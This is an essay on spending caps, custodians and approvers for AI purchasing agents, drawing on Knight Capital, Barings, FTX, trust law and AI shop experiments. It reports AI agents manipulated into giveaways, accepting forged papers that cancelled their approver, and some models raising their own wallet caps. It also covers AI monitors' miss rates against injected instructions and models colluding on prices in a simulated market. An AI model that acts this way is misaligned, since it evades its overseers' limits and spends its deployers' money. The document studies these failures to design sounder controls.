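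Power Peg had originally counted the shares it bought and stopped when the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that count elsewhere in the program and didn't retest Power Peg. So when 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending out smaller orders for each one, even after the customer's order was filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were filled but didn't pass this on to the router.

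In about 45 minutes the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and $3.15 billion of short positions. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

Knight had a $2 million position limit on the holding account for trades that its systems couldn't match to a customer's order. But Knight hadn't connected this limit to anything that could block an order, so the router kept trading and the account kept growing.

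Knight relied on people watching a screen. Its monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened, gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the holding account filling up when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell why and had no procedure for when to disconnect the router. In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started running Power Peg as well.

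Knight could have done better, because one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they breached a limit on profits and losses. Some other groups had position limits, but these did not count outstanding orders. The same omission would let Acme's two $4,000 requests through together. Knight's staff had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they complied.

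Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review, among other things, how its limits connected to its orders.

The small firm could easily end up with a system like Knight's by accident. Many accounts will email the owner when spending passes $5,000. If the agent places 30 orders while the owner is at lunch, the email will report the spending correctly, but the owner will read it too late to stop the orders.

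The Knight case is better evidence that an unconnected limit fails than that a connected one works. If a broker's controls stop a runaway program at $2 million, the SEC has no loss to investigate and the public is unlikely to hear of it. Public cases therefore can't show how often automatic limits succeed.

### Barings and FTX

Nick Leeson ran futures trading in Singapore for Barings, a British merchant bank, and also ran the back office that settled and recorded the trades. He hid his losses in an error account numbered 88888. By February 1995 the losses had passed £800 million, more than the bank's capital, and Barings collapsed.

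Barings' head office in London held the money and could have refused to send it. Leeson needed large sums for the deposits that the Singapore exchange required, and he told head office that much of the money was for clients. Head office kept paying without properly checking his requests against real clients' positions. Internal auditors had warned in 1994 that Leeson controlled both trading and the back office, and recommended that he give up the back office, but he still ran it when the bank failed.

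A separate office in London did hold the money, but this didn't help because the office's only information about what the money was for came from Leeson. A custodian that relies on the agent's word for the supplier, the price and the reason for an order is in much the same position. It can't tell a real order from an invented one, though it can still enforce a fixed total, which London apparently did not have for Leeson.

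FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, automatically limited losses from trading with borrowed money. If a customer's collateral ran too low, FTX's software sold off their positions before the losses could spread to others. The software exempted Alameda Research, a trading firm mostly owned by FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried. It also let Alameda's balance go far below zero, which meant Alameda was borrowing other customers' money. FTX also had customers send dollar deposits to bank accounts that Alameda controlled. Customers were left about $8 billion short, and in 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

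To an ordinary FTX customer, the limit would have looked much like one that a genuine custodian enforces. It was automatic and applied to nearly everyone, so a test from a normal account would have found nothing wrong. The owner of the small firm should therefore ask a custodian which people can exempt an agent from the cap, and whether the firm will find out when they do.

Neither Leeson nor Alameda faced an independent custodian, so these two cases provide little evidence of how well one performs. A custodian might have missed the fraud too, but Leeson would have had to fool or bribe it instead of entering false records himself.

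### What carries over to AI agents

The cases support the fairly narrow conclusion that a limit is much more likely to hold if someone other than the spender can refuse the money before it leaves, and doesn't depend on the spender for the figures. Knight's holding account could not block spending. Barings' London office could refuse to send money, but it relied on Leeson's figures. The veterans' money managers held the chequebooks only as long as the veterans agreed.

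I would put less weight on the idea that custodians need to be highly professional.

Most representative payees are unpaid relatives with no training, and the great majority seem to handle the money honestly. But payees usually know the beneficiary and often care about them, while a company that approves an AI agent's payments has no such tie to the deployer.

Speed is the most important difference between people and AI agents. A beneficiary whose payee hands over everything can waste about $880 before the next month's benefit arrives. An agent can request its whole monthly cap in a few seconds, so the small firm needs the automatic refusal that Knight lacked. Someone checking the account every Friday would be enough for Bill but too slow for the agent.

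People also resist limits in ways that software doesn't. In one study in the systematic review, people with a payee had more than three times the odds of feeling coerced. In another, having a relative as payee was associated with about twice the odds of family violence. At the mental health centre, a patient assaulted his money manager after she told him that his cheque hadn't arrived. An AI agent, however, can easily repeat or reword a refused request hundreds of times.

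On the other hand, a beneficiary can appeal SSA's choice of payee or report one who steals. The National Research Council found that complaints were an unreliable way to detect misuse, but they do reveal some cases. An AI agent that gets too much money, however, has no stake in reporting it.

Mistakes in markets can also be cheaper to undo. Knight's unwanted purchases and short sales totaled $6.65 billion, and it lost only about 7% of that because other traders were willing to take the shares. If the small firm's agent orders $9,000 of boxes printed with the wrong logo, the firm may not be able to resell them at all.

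## What makes a custodian independent, and how is it captured?

A custodian can be a separate company and still serve the agent, a seller or its own income instead of the deployer's limit. This is capture. Before the small firm hires a custodian, it should ask who can appoint and remove it, who pays it, who controls its software and channels, and whose account of the facts it relies on. A custodian can fail any one of these tests while passing the other three:

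| Test | A custodian that fails it |
|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | The agent has administrator rights over the firm's payment settings, so it can switch to another custodian |
| Pay | The packaging supplier pays the custodian a commission on each order |
| Software and channels | The agent's provider hosts the custodian's program and can change it without telling the firm |
| Facts | The custodian learns what an order is for only from the agent |

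The custodian needs independence from the agent, the agent's provider and the sellers. It doesn't need independence from the owner, whose limit it enforces.

A firm can easily overlook the test of software and channels, for example by choosing an AP2 product in which one company holds every role. How approvals reach the custodian matters as much as the software. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found that most of the ten AI models they tested raised their own wallet cap in at least one run when approval relied on something the models could reach.

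For appointment and pay, the firm can borrow from trust law.

### Removing a trustee

Suppose Bill's bank refuses him the $40,000 car and he wants a more generous trustee. If he could choose one himself, he would pick a friend, which would effectively remove the limit. But if nobody could remove the bank, it could neglect his money until he turned 55. According to *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law* (Sitkoff, 2004), the difficulty is setting the threshold for removal high enough that the trustee can defy the beneficiaries when the settlor would want it to, but low enough that it can't be lazy.

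American courts traditionally set a high threshold for removing a trustee. They removed trustees for dishonesty or a serious breach of trust, but not necessarily for smaller breaches or disagreements. They were even more reluctant to remove a trustee whom the settlor had chosen.

The Uniform Trust Code is somewhat more liberal. Under the Utah Code's *Removal of trustee* (2025), a settlor, a cotrustee or a qualified beneficiary can ask a court to remove a trustee on grounds that include persistent failure to run the trust effectively. All the qualified beneficiaries together can also ask without proving fault. But under the Maine Legislature's *Removal of trustee*, the court must still find that removal is best for all of them and consistent with the trust's material purposes, and that a suitable replacement is available. Bill's friend would probably fail these requirements, since the trust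 exists to keep Bill from spending the money.

Settlors can write their own rules instead. According to Sitkoff, they often make removal easier and commonly let beneficiaries replace the trustee as long as the new one is also independent.

The small firm needs a similar rule. The owner should be able to dismiss a careless custodian, and the agent should have no part in that decision. But replacing the custodian can also raise the cap. If a swindler persuades the owner to move to a "payment service" with no limit, the old custodian's $5,000 cap no longer protects the firm. A change of custodian should therefore require the same waiting period as an increase in the cap, and the old cap should stay in force until the change is complete.

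A new custodian might not investigate what its predecessor did. Trust law makes a successor trustee liable for unreasonably failing to discover and correct a predecessor's breach. Sitkoff notes that many professionally drafted trusts waive this duty, because many candidates would otherwise decline the job. The firm should expect custodians to be similarly reluctant, and pay separately for a review of the old custodian's conduct.

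### Why a trustee drifts, and who notices

A trustee owes the beneficiaries a duty of loyalty. It must manage the trust in their interests and can't profit from its position beyond its agreed pay, so Bill's bank couldn't secretly take a commission from the car dealer. But a trustee can still be tempted to profit this way, and the duty of loyalty doesn't make it work hard.

Sitkoff illustrates the problem with a property broker on a 5% commission. Another $10 of effort would raise the sale price by $100, but the broker would get only $5 of that and so doesn't bother. The owner can't tell that the broker held back, because a weak market would also explain a disappointing price. A 15% commission would solve this case, but no commission short of the whole price solves every case.

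Economists call the resulting losses agency costs. Here an "agent" is anyone, such as the broker or a trustee, who acts for someone else (the "principal"). Agency costs include what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on showing it is trustworthy, and whatever loss remains. An extra safeguard is worth adding only if it reduces the total.

A trust has two such relationships, because the trustee can let down the settlor as well as the beneficiaries. Suppose Bill offers the bank $20,000 to hand over the other $280,000 now. The bank would be ignoring his parent's instructions, but Sitkoff points out that such a deal raises no loyalty problem if the beneficiaries are competent adults who agree to it. Bill wouldn't sue, and under the traditional rule his parent couldn't have sued even while alive, because only beneficiaries could bring a claim for breach of trust.

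A deployer can sue its custodian, but it may not bother. If a custodian overcharges 1,000 small firms by $20 each, it gains $20,000, and no single firm has much reason to investigate. Sitkoff describes a similar free-rider problem among trust beneficiaries.

Some settlors appoint a trust protector to watch the trustee. The protector is often an unpaid friend who can replace the trustee but doesn't manage the property, and so doesn't need a trustee's skills. A protector may also be lazy or disloyal, but Sitkoff expects the benefit to outweigh that risk. The small firm could give the role to its outside accountant, with power to dismiss the custodian but not to approve payments. An owner who is alive to watch the custodian needs a protector less than a parent who left a trust at death. The accountant would be most useful when the owner is away or has been deceived.

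### When one party decides and another pays

If the small firm leaves its money at its bank and hires another company to approve payments, the arrangement resembles a directed trust, in which a "trust director" makes certain decisions and a trustee holds the property and carries out those decisions. Morley and Sitkoff, who helped draft the uniform act on these trusts, explain it in *Making Directed Trusts Work* (2018). The act's basic principle is that whoever holds a power also has the duties that go with it. The director has the same duties as a trustee in a like position, according to notes on the act from the Maine Legislature. The trustee must take reasonable action to carry out the director's decisions, unless doing so would be "willful misconduct" by the trustee.

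Suppose a director tells the trustee to sell trust property to the director's spouse at a bargain price. Morley and Sitkoff found that states disagreed about whether a trustee who complies is liable. In Delaware, Illinois, Texas and Virginia, the trustee was liable only if its own conduct was willful or intentional misconduct, and Delaware's definition excluded even recklessness. In Alaska, Nevada, New Hampshire and South Dakota, a literal reading of the statutes would excuse the trustee even if it knew the sale was a breach.

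The uniform act's drafters preferred to keep some duty for directed trustees, partly because they doubted that judges would accept a trustee with none. In a 2002 Virginia case, the court didn't blame a directed trustee for failing to question a risky concentration of investments, but still held it liable for not warning the beneficiaries. The uniform act rejects that duty to warn.

A firm that relies on its bank as a second check could therefore get less protection than it expects. A directed trustee must take care that an instruction is within the director's power, and must refuse an oral instruction if the trust requires a written one. It doesn't have to consider whether the instruction is sensible. A bank with only these duties could confirm that an approval came from the right company and still pay a fake supplier.

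The trustee and the director can also rely on each other's information. According to the Washington State Legislature's summary of its act, neither is liable for doing so unless it commits willful misconduct, and neither has a duty to monitor the other. This saves them from repeating each other's work. But if the approving company got its facts from the agent, those facts may be unchecked.

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, which depends on who has the information. Barings' London office had formal authority over Leeson's requests but little real authority. A custodian could avoid this by getting invoices directly from suppliers and delivery records from the firm's storeroom. This would slow orders and cost money, and a dishonest supplier could still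 send a false invoice.

The uniform act also voids a director's release of a trustee from liability if the trustee obtained it through improper conduct or the director didn't know the material facts. The small firm should copy this rule, because a custodian might ask the owner to click "accept" on each monthly statement and so give up any claims about that month. The contract should say that the click doesn't cover anything the statement left out.

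### What honest reporting must be worth

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal article 1986), Tirole argues that coalitions within an organisation can considerably reduce supervisory effort and communication. The model has a principal, a supervisor and an agent, whose actions the principal can't directly observe. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence, which it can report or hide but can't forge. The agent may bribe the supervisor to hide it.

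For the small firm, the owner is the principal and the custodian is the supervisor. Say that hiding an overspend is worth G to someone, who would therefore pay the custodian at most G. Secret money is usually worth less to the custodian than its face value, because the custodian has to disguise it and could get caught. If each dollar of bribe is worth k dollars to the custodian, the largest possible bribe is worth kG. Let s be what the custodian gains by reporting honestly instead of hiding the evidence. In this simplified version of the model, bribery doesn't pay if

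s ≥ kG.

Suppose the agent has exceeded its cap by $2,000, hiding this is worth the full $2,000 to someone, and k is 0.5. Honest reporting must then earn the custodian at least 0.5 × $2,000 = $1,000. If reporting earned only $200, the custodian would do better by taking any bribe above $400. With a $1,000 reward, a bribe would have to exceed $2,000, which is more than hiding the overrun is worth.

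If the owner offered a $1,000 bonus for each overspend the custodian reports, a real custodian could approve an overspend, then report it and collect the bonus. The custodian in the model can't forge evidence, but a real one wouldn't need to, because the overspend would have happened.

A penalty for hiding overspends avoids this. If audits catch one hidden overspend in ten, a $10,000 penalty costs a dishonest custodian $1,000 on average, which is enough. The custodian must be able to pay, so the firm might ask for a bond, which is money or a guarantee set aside for this purpose.

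The Uniform Trust Code rarely requires trustees to post bonds. According to the Kansas Judicial Council, Kansas previously required many trustees to post a bond of at least 125% of the value of the personal property they held. For a $5,000 account, the minimum bond would be $6,250. That would cover the loss of the whole account but not a $10,000 penalty, so a bond large enough to compensate the firm can still be too small to deter the custodian.

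The amounts also grow with the custodian's business. If a seller could gain $2,000 from each of 1,000 firms by corrupting the custodian they share, the seller would pay up to $2 million, and honesty would have to be worth $1 million to the custodian. But a custodian with 1,000 customers also has more to lose if they find out.

Someone might also pay the custodian in advance to stop monitoring. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and shows that the principal can ignore it when supervision is likely to produce information with little effort. An automatic check takes little effort, so a custodian saves little by skipping it. The greater danger is that someone pays for an exemption like the one FTX's software gave Alameda.

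### When the bribe comes from a seller

In Tirole's model, the agent pays the bribe because it benefits from the secret. An AI agent has no money of its own and may want nothing for itself, so it may never offer a bribe. But a seller has money and a motive, and it can approach the custodian without involving the agent, so the firm is exposed even if the agent is perfectly obedient.

The size of G depends on the seller. If a genuine supplier sells the firm $2,000 of parts that cost the supplier $1,400, it gains $600. With k at 0.5, honesty then needs to be worth only $300. A fake supplier that ships nothing gains the whole $2,000, so honesty needs to be worth $1,000 again. A penalty that deters a genuine but pushy supplier could therefore be much too small to deter a fake one.

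A seller can often pay the custodian openly by calling the payment a referral fee or part of a partnership. The custodian doesn't have to disguise this money, so k is close to 1 and honesty must be worth almost $2,000. A trustee's duty of loyalty generally rules out such payments unless the beneficiary consents, but an ordinary service contract might not. The firm should ban these payments in writing, or require the custodian to pass them on to the firm. The firm should also forbid the custodian from approving extra payments to itself, since a hijacked agent could offer it a bribe from the firm's own account.

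### A fee on every payment

A custodian that earns a percentage of every payment has an incentive to favour spending, even if nobody bribes it. At 1%, it earns $50 if the agent spends the full $5,000 and another $20 if it lets through $2,000 more, but nothing for refusing a payment.

The firm can easily deter a custodian that would gain $20 by letting the extra $2,000 through. If the custodian has to refund any payment over the cap, and the firm notices only one in twenty, letting the extra $2,000 through costs the custodian $100 on average.

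The fee does more harm when the custodian breaks no rule. It might recommend a higher cap whenever the agent reaches the old one, or put less effort into finding duplicate orders. If 10,000 customers raise their caps from $5,000 to $8,000 and their agents spend the difference, the custodian earns another $300,000 a month without exceeding anyone's limit. The credit card with a low limit has this problem too, because the issuing bank generally earns a share of the fee shops pay on each purchase.

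### The remedies and their costs

A custodian paid a flat $50 a month earns the same whether it approves or refuses an order, and whether or not it looks carefully. Suppose a closer look at a $1,200 order would cost the custodian $10 and save the firm $100 on average. Like Sitkoff's broker, the custodian has no financial reason to take that closer look. A flat fee works well for a program that only applies the cap. A custodian with discretion should also bear some liability for bad approvals, but if it bears too much, it will refuse good orders to protect itself.

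Hiring two custodians makes bribery harder if both must approve each payment. In the $2,000 example, honesty would have to be worth at least $500 to each, so the total is still $1,000, but a secret between more people is harder to keep, which lowers k. If either custodian can approve alone, adding the second makes bribery easier, because a briber can choose the cheaper of the two. A second custodian adds little if both run the same program or get their facts from the same agent.

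The official comments that the Kansas Judicial Council reproduces describe multiple trustees as a safeguard against "eccentricity or misconduct". They also warn that responsibility becomes confused, that getting everyone's consent can be burdensome, and that an even number of trustees can deadlock. Deadlock is less serious for a purchasing agent, because the payment can wait until the owner decides. The firm should require each custodian to try to stop serious misconduct by the other, as the Code does for cotrustees, instead of copying the directed trust rule that neither has to monitor the other. For a $5,000 cap, however, a second custodian may cost more in monthly fees than it saves.

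An outside audit should cover the custodian's program, its list of exemptions, every change to the cap and a sample of payments. At $300 a month, an audit for one small firm would cost 6% of the cap. A custodian with 10,000 customers could spread the cost of one audit among them, but it would then choose and pay its own auditor. The firm should therefore ask the same questions about the auditor's appointment and pay as it asked about the custodian's.

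A delay before the cap can rise is cheaper and probably better value. If the owner asks to raise it from $5,000 to $8,000, the custodian could notify the accountant and wait 48 hours, which gives the owner time to reconsider if someone has talked them into it. The delay must be compulsory, since few of the veterans in Rosen's first trial agreed to a voluntary one.

The delay hurts the firm when the need is real. If a machine breaks and the agent has $1,000 left for a $4,000 part, the firm can't wait two days for a higher cap. The owner can buy the part with a card the agent can't access. This exception is much safer than an emergency button that raises the cap immediately, since a swindler would claim an emergency.

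The owner, the accountant and the custodian should each be able to lower the cap immediately, even to zero, without anyone else's approval. Only the owner should be able to raise it, and only after the delay. The rules differ because a mistaken cut might hold up an order for boxes, while a mistaken rise could cost thousands of dollars. To keep the custodian from using this power to pressure the firm, for example during a dispute over fees, the owner should be able to restore the previous cap without the usual delay. The owner should first call whoever made the cut, in case they were responding to a real attack.

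## How well do human and AI approvers hold a limit?

A custodian that only applies the $5,000 cap will pay for another $1,200 of boxes even if the small firm has a storeroom full of them. To stop that purchase, the firm needs an approver, a person or AI model that decides whether to allow a particular purchase. An approver can ask what the boxes are for, but an approver who considers reasons can also accept bad ones.

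### An AI shop with and without a manager

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, had versions of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it alone for about a month in the first phase. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, found suppliers and set prices, while Andon's staff restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler. Claudius was instructed to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

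The customers, who were Anthropic employees, soon talked Claudius into handing out discount codes. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when nearly every customer was staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Its steepest loss came from buying a lot of metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. A spending cap would have limited its cube purchases but not the discounts, since no money leaves the account when a shop sells too cheaply.

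Anthropic's phase two report on *Project Vend* (2025) describes newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5), better tools and an AI manager. The manager, a "CEO" named Seymour Cash, told Claudius that every financial decision needed the CEO's approval and that every price had to give a margin of at least 50%.

Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. The CEO refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Some of those customers may have deserved leniency, so the ratio alone doesn't prove that the CEO was too soft. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which is stronger evidence. The CEO had replaced discounts with more expensive concessions, since a refund or credit gives up the whole price rather than part of it.

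The shop did start to make money, though Anthropic suspects this happened despite the CEO. Anthropic gives more credit to procedures, such as making Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

### The Wall Street Journal's vending machine

In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal let Claudius, an AI agent, run a vending machine in its newsroom. Joanna Stern reported, in an account republished by To Vima, that the first version, on Sonnet 3.7, was strict while it had only a few customers. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. After more than 140 messages from one reporter, Claudius announced a free-for-all that was meant to last a day. When another reporter cited a fake company rule, Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and ended more than $1,000 in the red.

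The second version ran on Sonnet 4.5 and reported to the CEO. For a while it rejected price cuts and special requests. Then a reporter produced forged board papers that suspended the CEO's power to approve anything. The CEO accepted them, and everything was free again.

The forged papers removed the approver altogether, so the forger didn't need to argue for any particular price. They would not have affected a till programmed with a minimum price. Anthropic and Andon suggested that the long message history may have crowded out the models' instructions, and Anthropic said that this version of Claude had fewer safeguards than the one it offers to users.

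In November 2024, a player in the Freysa contest talked an AI agent into releasing a prize fund of about $47,000, despite its instructions never to release the money.

### Newer models

These shop models are now well out of date, and later ones seem harder to fool. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists tried to mislead Vendo, a newer Andon agent that was buying supplies for a conference. One of them gave it a forged letter on hotel letterhead, which Vendo rejected. A single rejected forgery is weak evidence, but the older CEO failed a similar test.

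Vendo had more trouble with its records. It received dozens of requests at once, lost track of several orders, and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference. An approver that relied on these records would have been wrong about what the firm had bought, even though nobody had tampered with them.

A model can also fail to follow its own rules. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, the AI manager of Andon's San Francisco shop, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written. In a simulated market described in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished that test with the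 highest average balance, $11,182, but that balance doesn't measure how well it holds a limit.

Luna started with $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Five months later it had $60,000, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). It lost about $8,000 a month, which many reasonable monthly caps would allow.

The AI manager of Andon's café in Stockholm made smaller mistakes of the same kind. According to *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), in its first week of stocking up it ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. A $5,000 cap would have allowed all these purchases, but any barista could have refused the eggs. The baristas knew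 what was in the kitchen, though they weren't necessarily better judges of purchasing.

### When the approver and the agent are the same model

Anthropic says the CEO in Project Vend shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. In one case, an engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed now. Neither agent flagged a problem, and another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

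Two copies of a model have had the same training, so they tend to lack the same knowledge and to find the same arguments convincing. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 orders, 50 of them bad, and the approver normally misses one bad order in ten. If its mistakes had nothing to do with the agent's, about 5 bad orders would get through. But those 50 orders have already fooled one copy of the model. If they fool the second copy 60% of the time, 30 get through. (The 60% is invented. The point is that a firm can't work out the real figure from the approver's average score.)

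The choice of approver could matter a good deal. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 missed every double bill and Claude Opus 5.5 missed none. If the small firm's agent runs on Sonnet 5.5, a second copy of Sonnet might well approve the same double bills, while Opus would probably catch them. So even a different model from the same company can help, though the two may share other weaknesses.

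### AI approvers in use now

The most detailed current figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In its "auto mode", an AI approver reviews the agent's riskier actions before they happen. These actions are computer commands rather than purchases, so the rates below may not apply to a purchasing agent.

In this case the approver and the agent are both Claude models. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the approver sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. The agent therefore can't talk the approver into a bad decision, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the approver. When Anthropic included this material, the approver did worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. But without it, the approver can't tell whether the agent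 found a detail or made it up. An approver for the small firm could work the same way, from the owner's instructions, the order and the supplier's invoice.

In Anthropic's test, the approver missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A purchasing approver could easily make the same mistake, for example by reading "restock the packaging" as consent to buy a year's supply.

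The approver starts with a quick check that errs towards blocking, then considers any flagged action more carefully before refusing it. With both steps, it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The quick check alone missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones, which would be maddening for a programmer whose agent runs hundreds of commands a day. If the same rates applied to a firm with 30 good orders a month, the quick check alone would hold up two or three of them a month, and the two steps together would hold up about one every eight months. A firm that small might reasonably prefer the quick check alone.

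Newer results are better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approver's miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 attacks using hidden instructions on three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Little of that is due to the approver, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. OpenAI's automatic reviewer made more difference, reducing the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published these figures.

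A 7% miss rate matters more if the agent can try again. If each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through would be

1 − 0.93ⁿ,

which is 20% for three attempts, 52% for ten and 97% for fifty. Real attempts aren't independent, because an approver that has refused a request once will probably refuse it again. But an agent can reword it, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The small firm's custodian should have a similar rule. A cap doesn't need one, since the fiftieth request for $9,000 fails for the same reason as the first.

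### How carefully people approve

An alternative is to ask a person for approval. Anthropic's earlier report found that users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. Most of the requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would accept most of them too, so a high acceptance rate isn't alarming by itself.

To find out how careful people are, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The AI approver blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

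A small firm can't assume that a human will catch whatever the AI misses. The AI approver missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Requiring both approvals would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have taken many clicks.

Anthropic sells the AI approver, and the testers were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, so an owner with $1,200 at risk may well read more carefully. But real sessions showed a difference in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users mostly choose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of this gap.

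Researchers call the problem approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that practitioners became less careful over time and clicked through familiar requests, especially when they were in a hurry. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that users have to supervise the agent while doing their own work. Some stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and computer files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do.

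Asking for approval more often can therefore make a firm less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two reviewers, one who gets five requests and reads each of them, and another who has reached the three-hundredth and approves a malicious action out of habit. It concludes that the safest rate of asking is below "ask about everything".

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant tried to do seven things that nobody had asked for, including buying $12 of travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass. Of the 34 people who reviewed each action individually, 12 allowed the insurance and 11 allowed the pass.

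Another group could set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. Of the 35 people in this group, 31 set spending to "ask", but 19 of those 31 then approved the insurance and 19 approved the pass, so "ask" was a weak limit. Even if the other four had refused both, 54% of the group would have approved each purchase, compared with about a third of the people who had no rules. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited part of this group later, without random assignment, and some people may have approved the pass because they liked the idea of a lounge.

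The small firm's owner has an easier job than a programmer, with 30 orders a month to approve rather than 300 commands a day. It still makes sense to ask the owner for fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. The difference suggests that people do read some of what they are asked to approve, though plans may just contain more to disagree with. The owner might give more attention to a purchasing plan at the start of the month than to the thirtieth order they approve by fingerprint in ChatGPT Wallet.

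### Approving something other than what appears on the screen

A careful approver can still approve the wrong transaction if the screen is wrong. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The signers' screens showed a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on the same weakness in AI agents, called "approval laundering".

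An owner can't solve this by reading the screen more carefully. The custodian has to check the actual payment instruction anyway, so it should take the payee and amount from that instruction and show them to the owner on a device the agent can't change.

### Rules and judgment together

The firm can use a fixed rule, an approver's judgment, or both. In the combined design, the custodian pays an amount x only if

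spent + held + x ≤ cap, **and** the approver agrees.

The approver can refuse a payment that fits under the cap, but can't approve one that exceeds it. Mrs Eaton's will set the same kind of fixed limit on her trustees' discretion.

| Request | Fixed rule alone | Judgment alone | Judgment under a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 order with a persuasive explanation | Refuses | May pay | Refuses |
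| Forged papers that cancel the limit | Ignores them | May accept them | The approver may accept them, but the cap stays |
| 100 requests for $200 each in one afternoon | Pays the first 25 | May pay all 100 | Pays 25 at most |
| $1,200 of boxes the firm doesn't need | Pays | Refuses, if the approver knows the stock | Refuses, if the approver knows the stock |
| Fake $2,000 invoice | Pays, if it fits under the cap | Often refuses | Often refuses |
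| Genuine $4,000 emergency with $1,000 left | Refuses | Can pay | Refuses, so the owner must pay another way |

The combined design is the best of these for the small firm. A fooled or corrupt approver can't raise total spending above $5,000, because it can only block payments that the cap allows. The approver's judgment also reduces waste below the cap. If a swindler sends $4,000 of fake invoices in a month and the approver stops 89% of them by value, the firm loses $440 on average.

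The design is clearly worse than judgment alone only in the emergency in the last row, for which the owner needs the separate card. If the approver could raise the cap for a good reason, the limit would again depend on judgment alone, and a swindler would only have to supply a reason, as the Journal's reporters did.

Claude Code combines the two in a similar way, since a user's fixed rules generally apply before the AI approver sees an action. Anthropic has also added "hard denies", which are kinds of action that the approver is never supposed to allow, such as sending secrets outside the company. These are weaker than a cap, because the approver must recognise that an action belongs to a forbidden kind, while a custodian enforcing a cap only has to compare the amount with the limit.

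The custodian should check a request against the cap before asking the owner to approve it, so that nobody reviews an order it can't pay for. If the owner then takes a day to answer, the agent may have spent the money on something else, so the custodian must either hold the money before asking or check the cap again after the owner agrees. Holding the money is simpler, but an agent with several doubtful requests waiting could tie up its whole budget, so the holds should expire if the owner doesn't answer. Letting them expire is safe because, unlike with a payment already on its way, the custodian hasn't yet released anything that a supplier could charge.

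An AI approver can review all 30 orders without getting tired. The owner should see only the few where they are likely to know something the AI doesn't, such as a first order from a new supplier, an order paid to a changed bank account, or an order of 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

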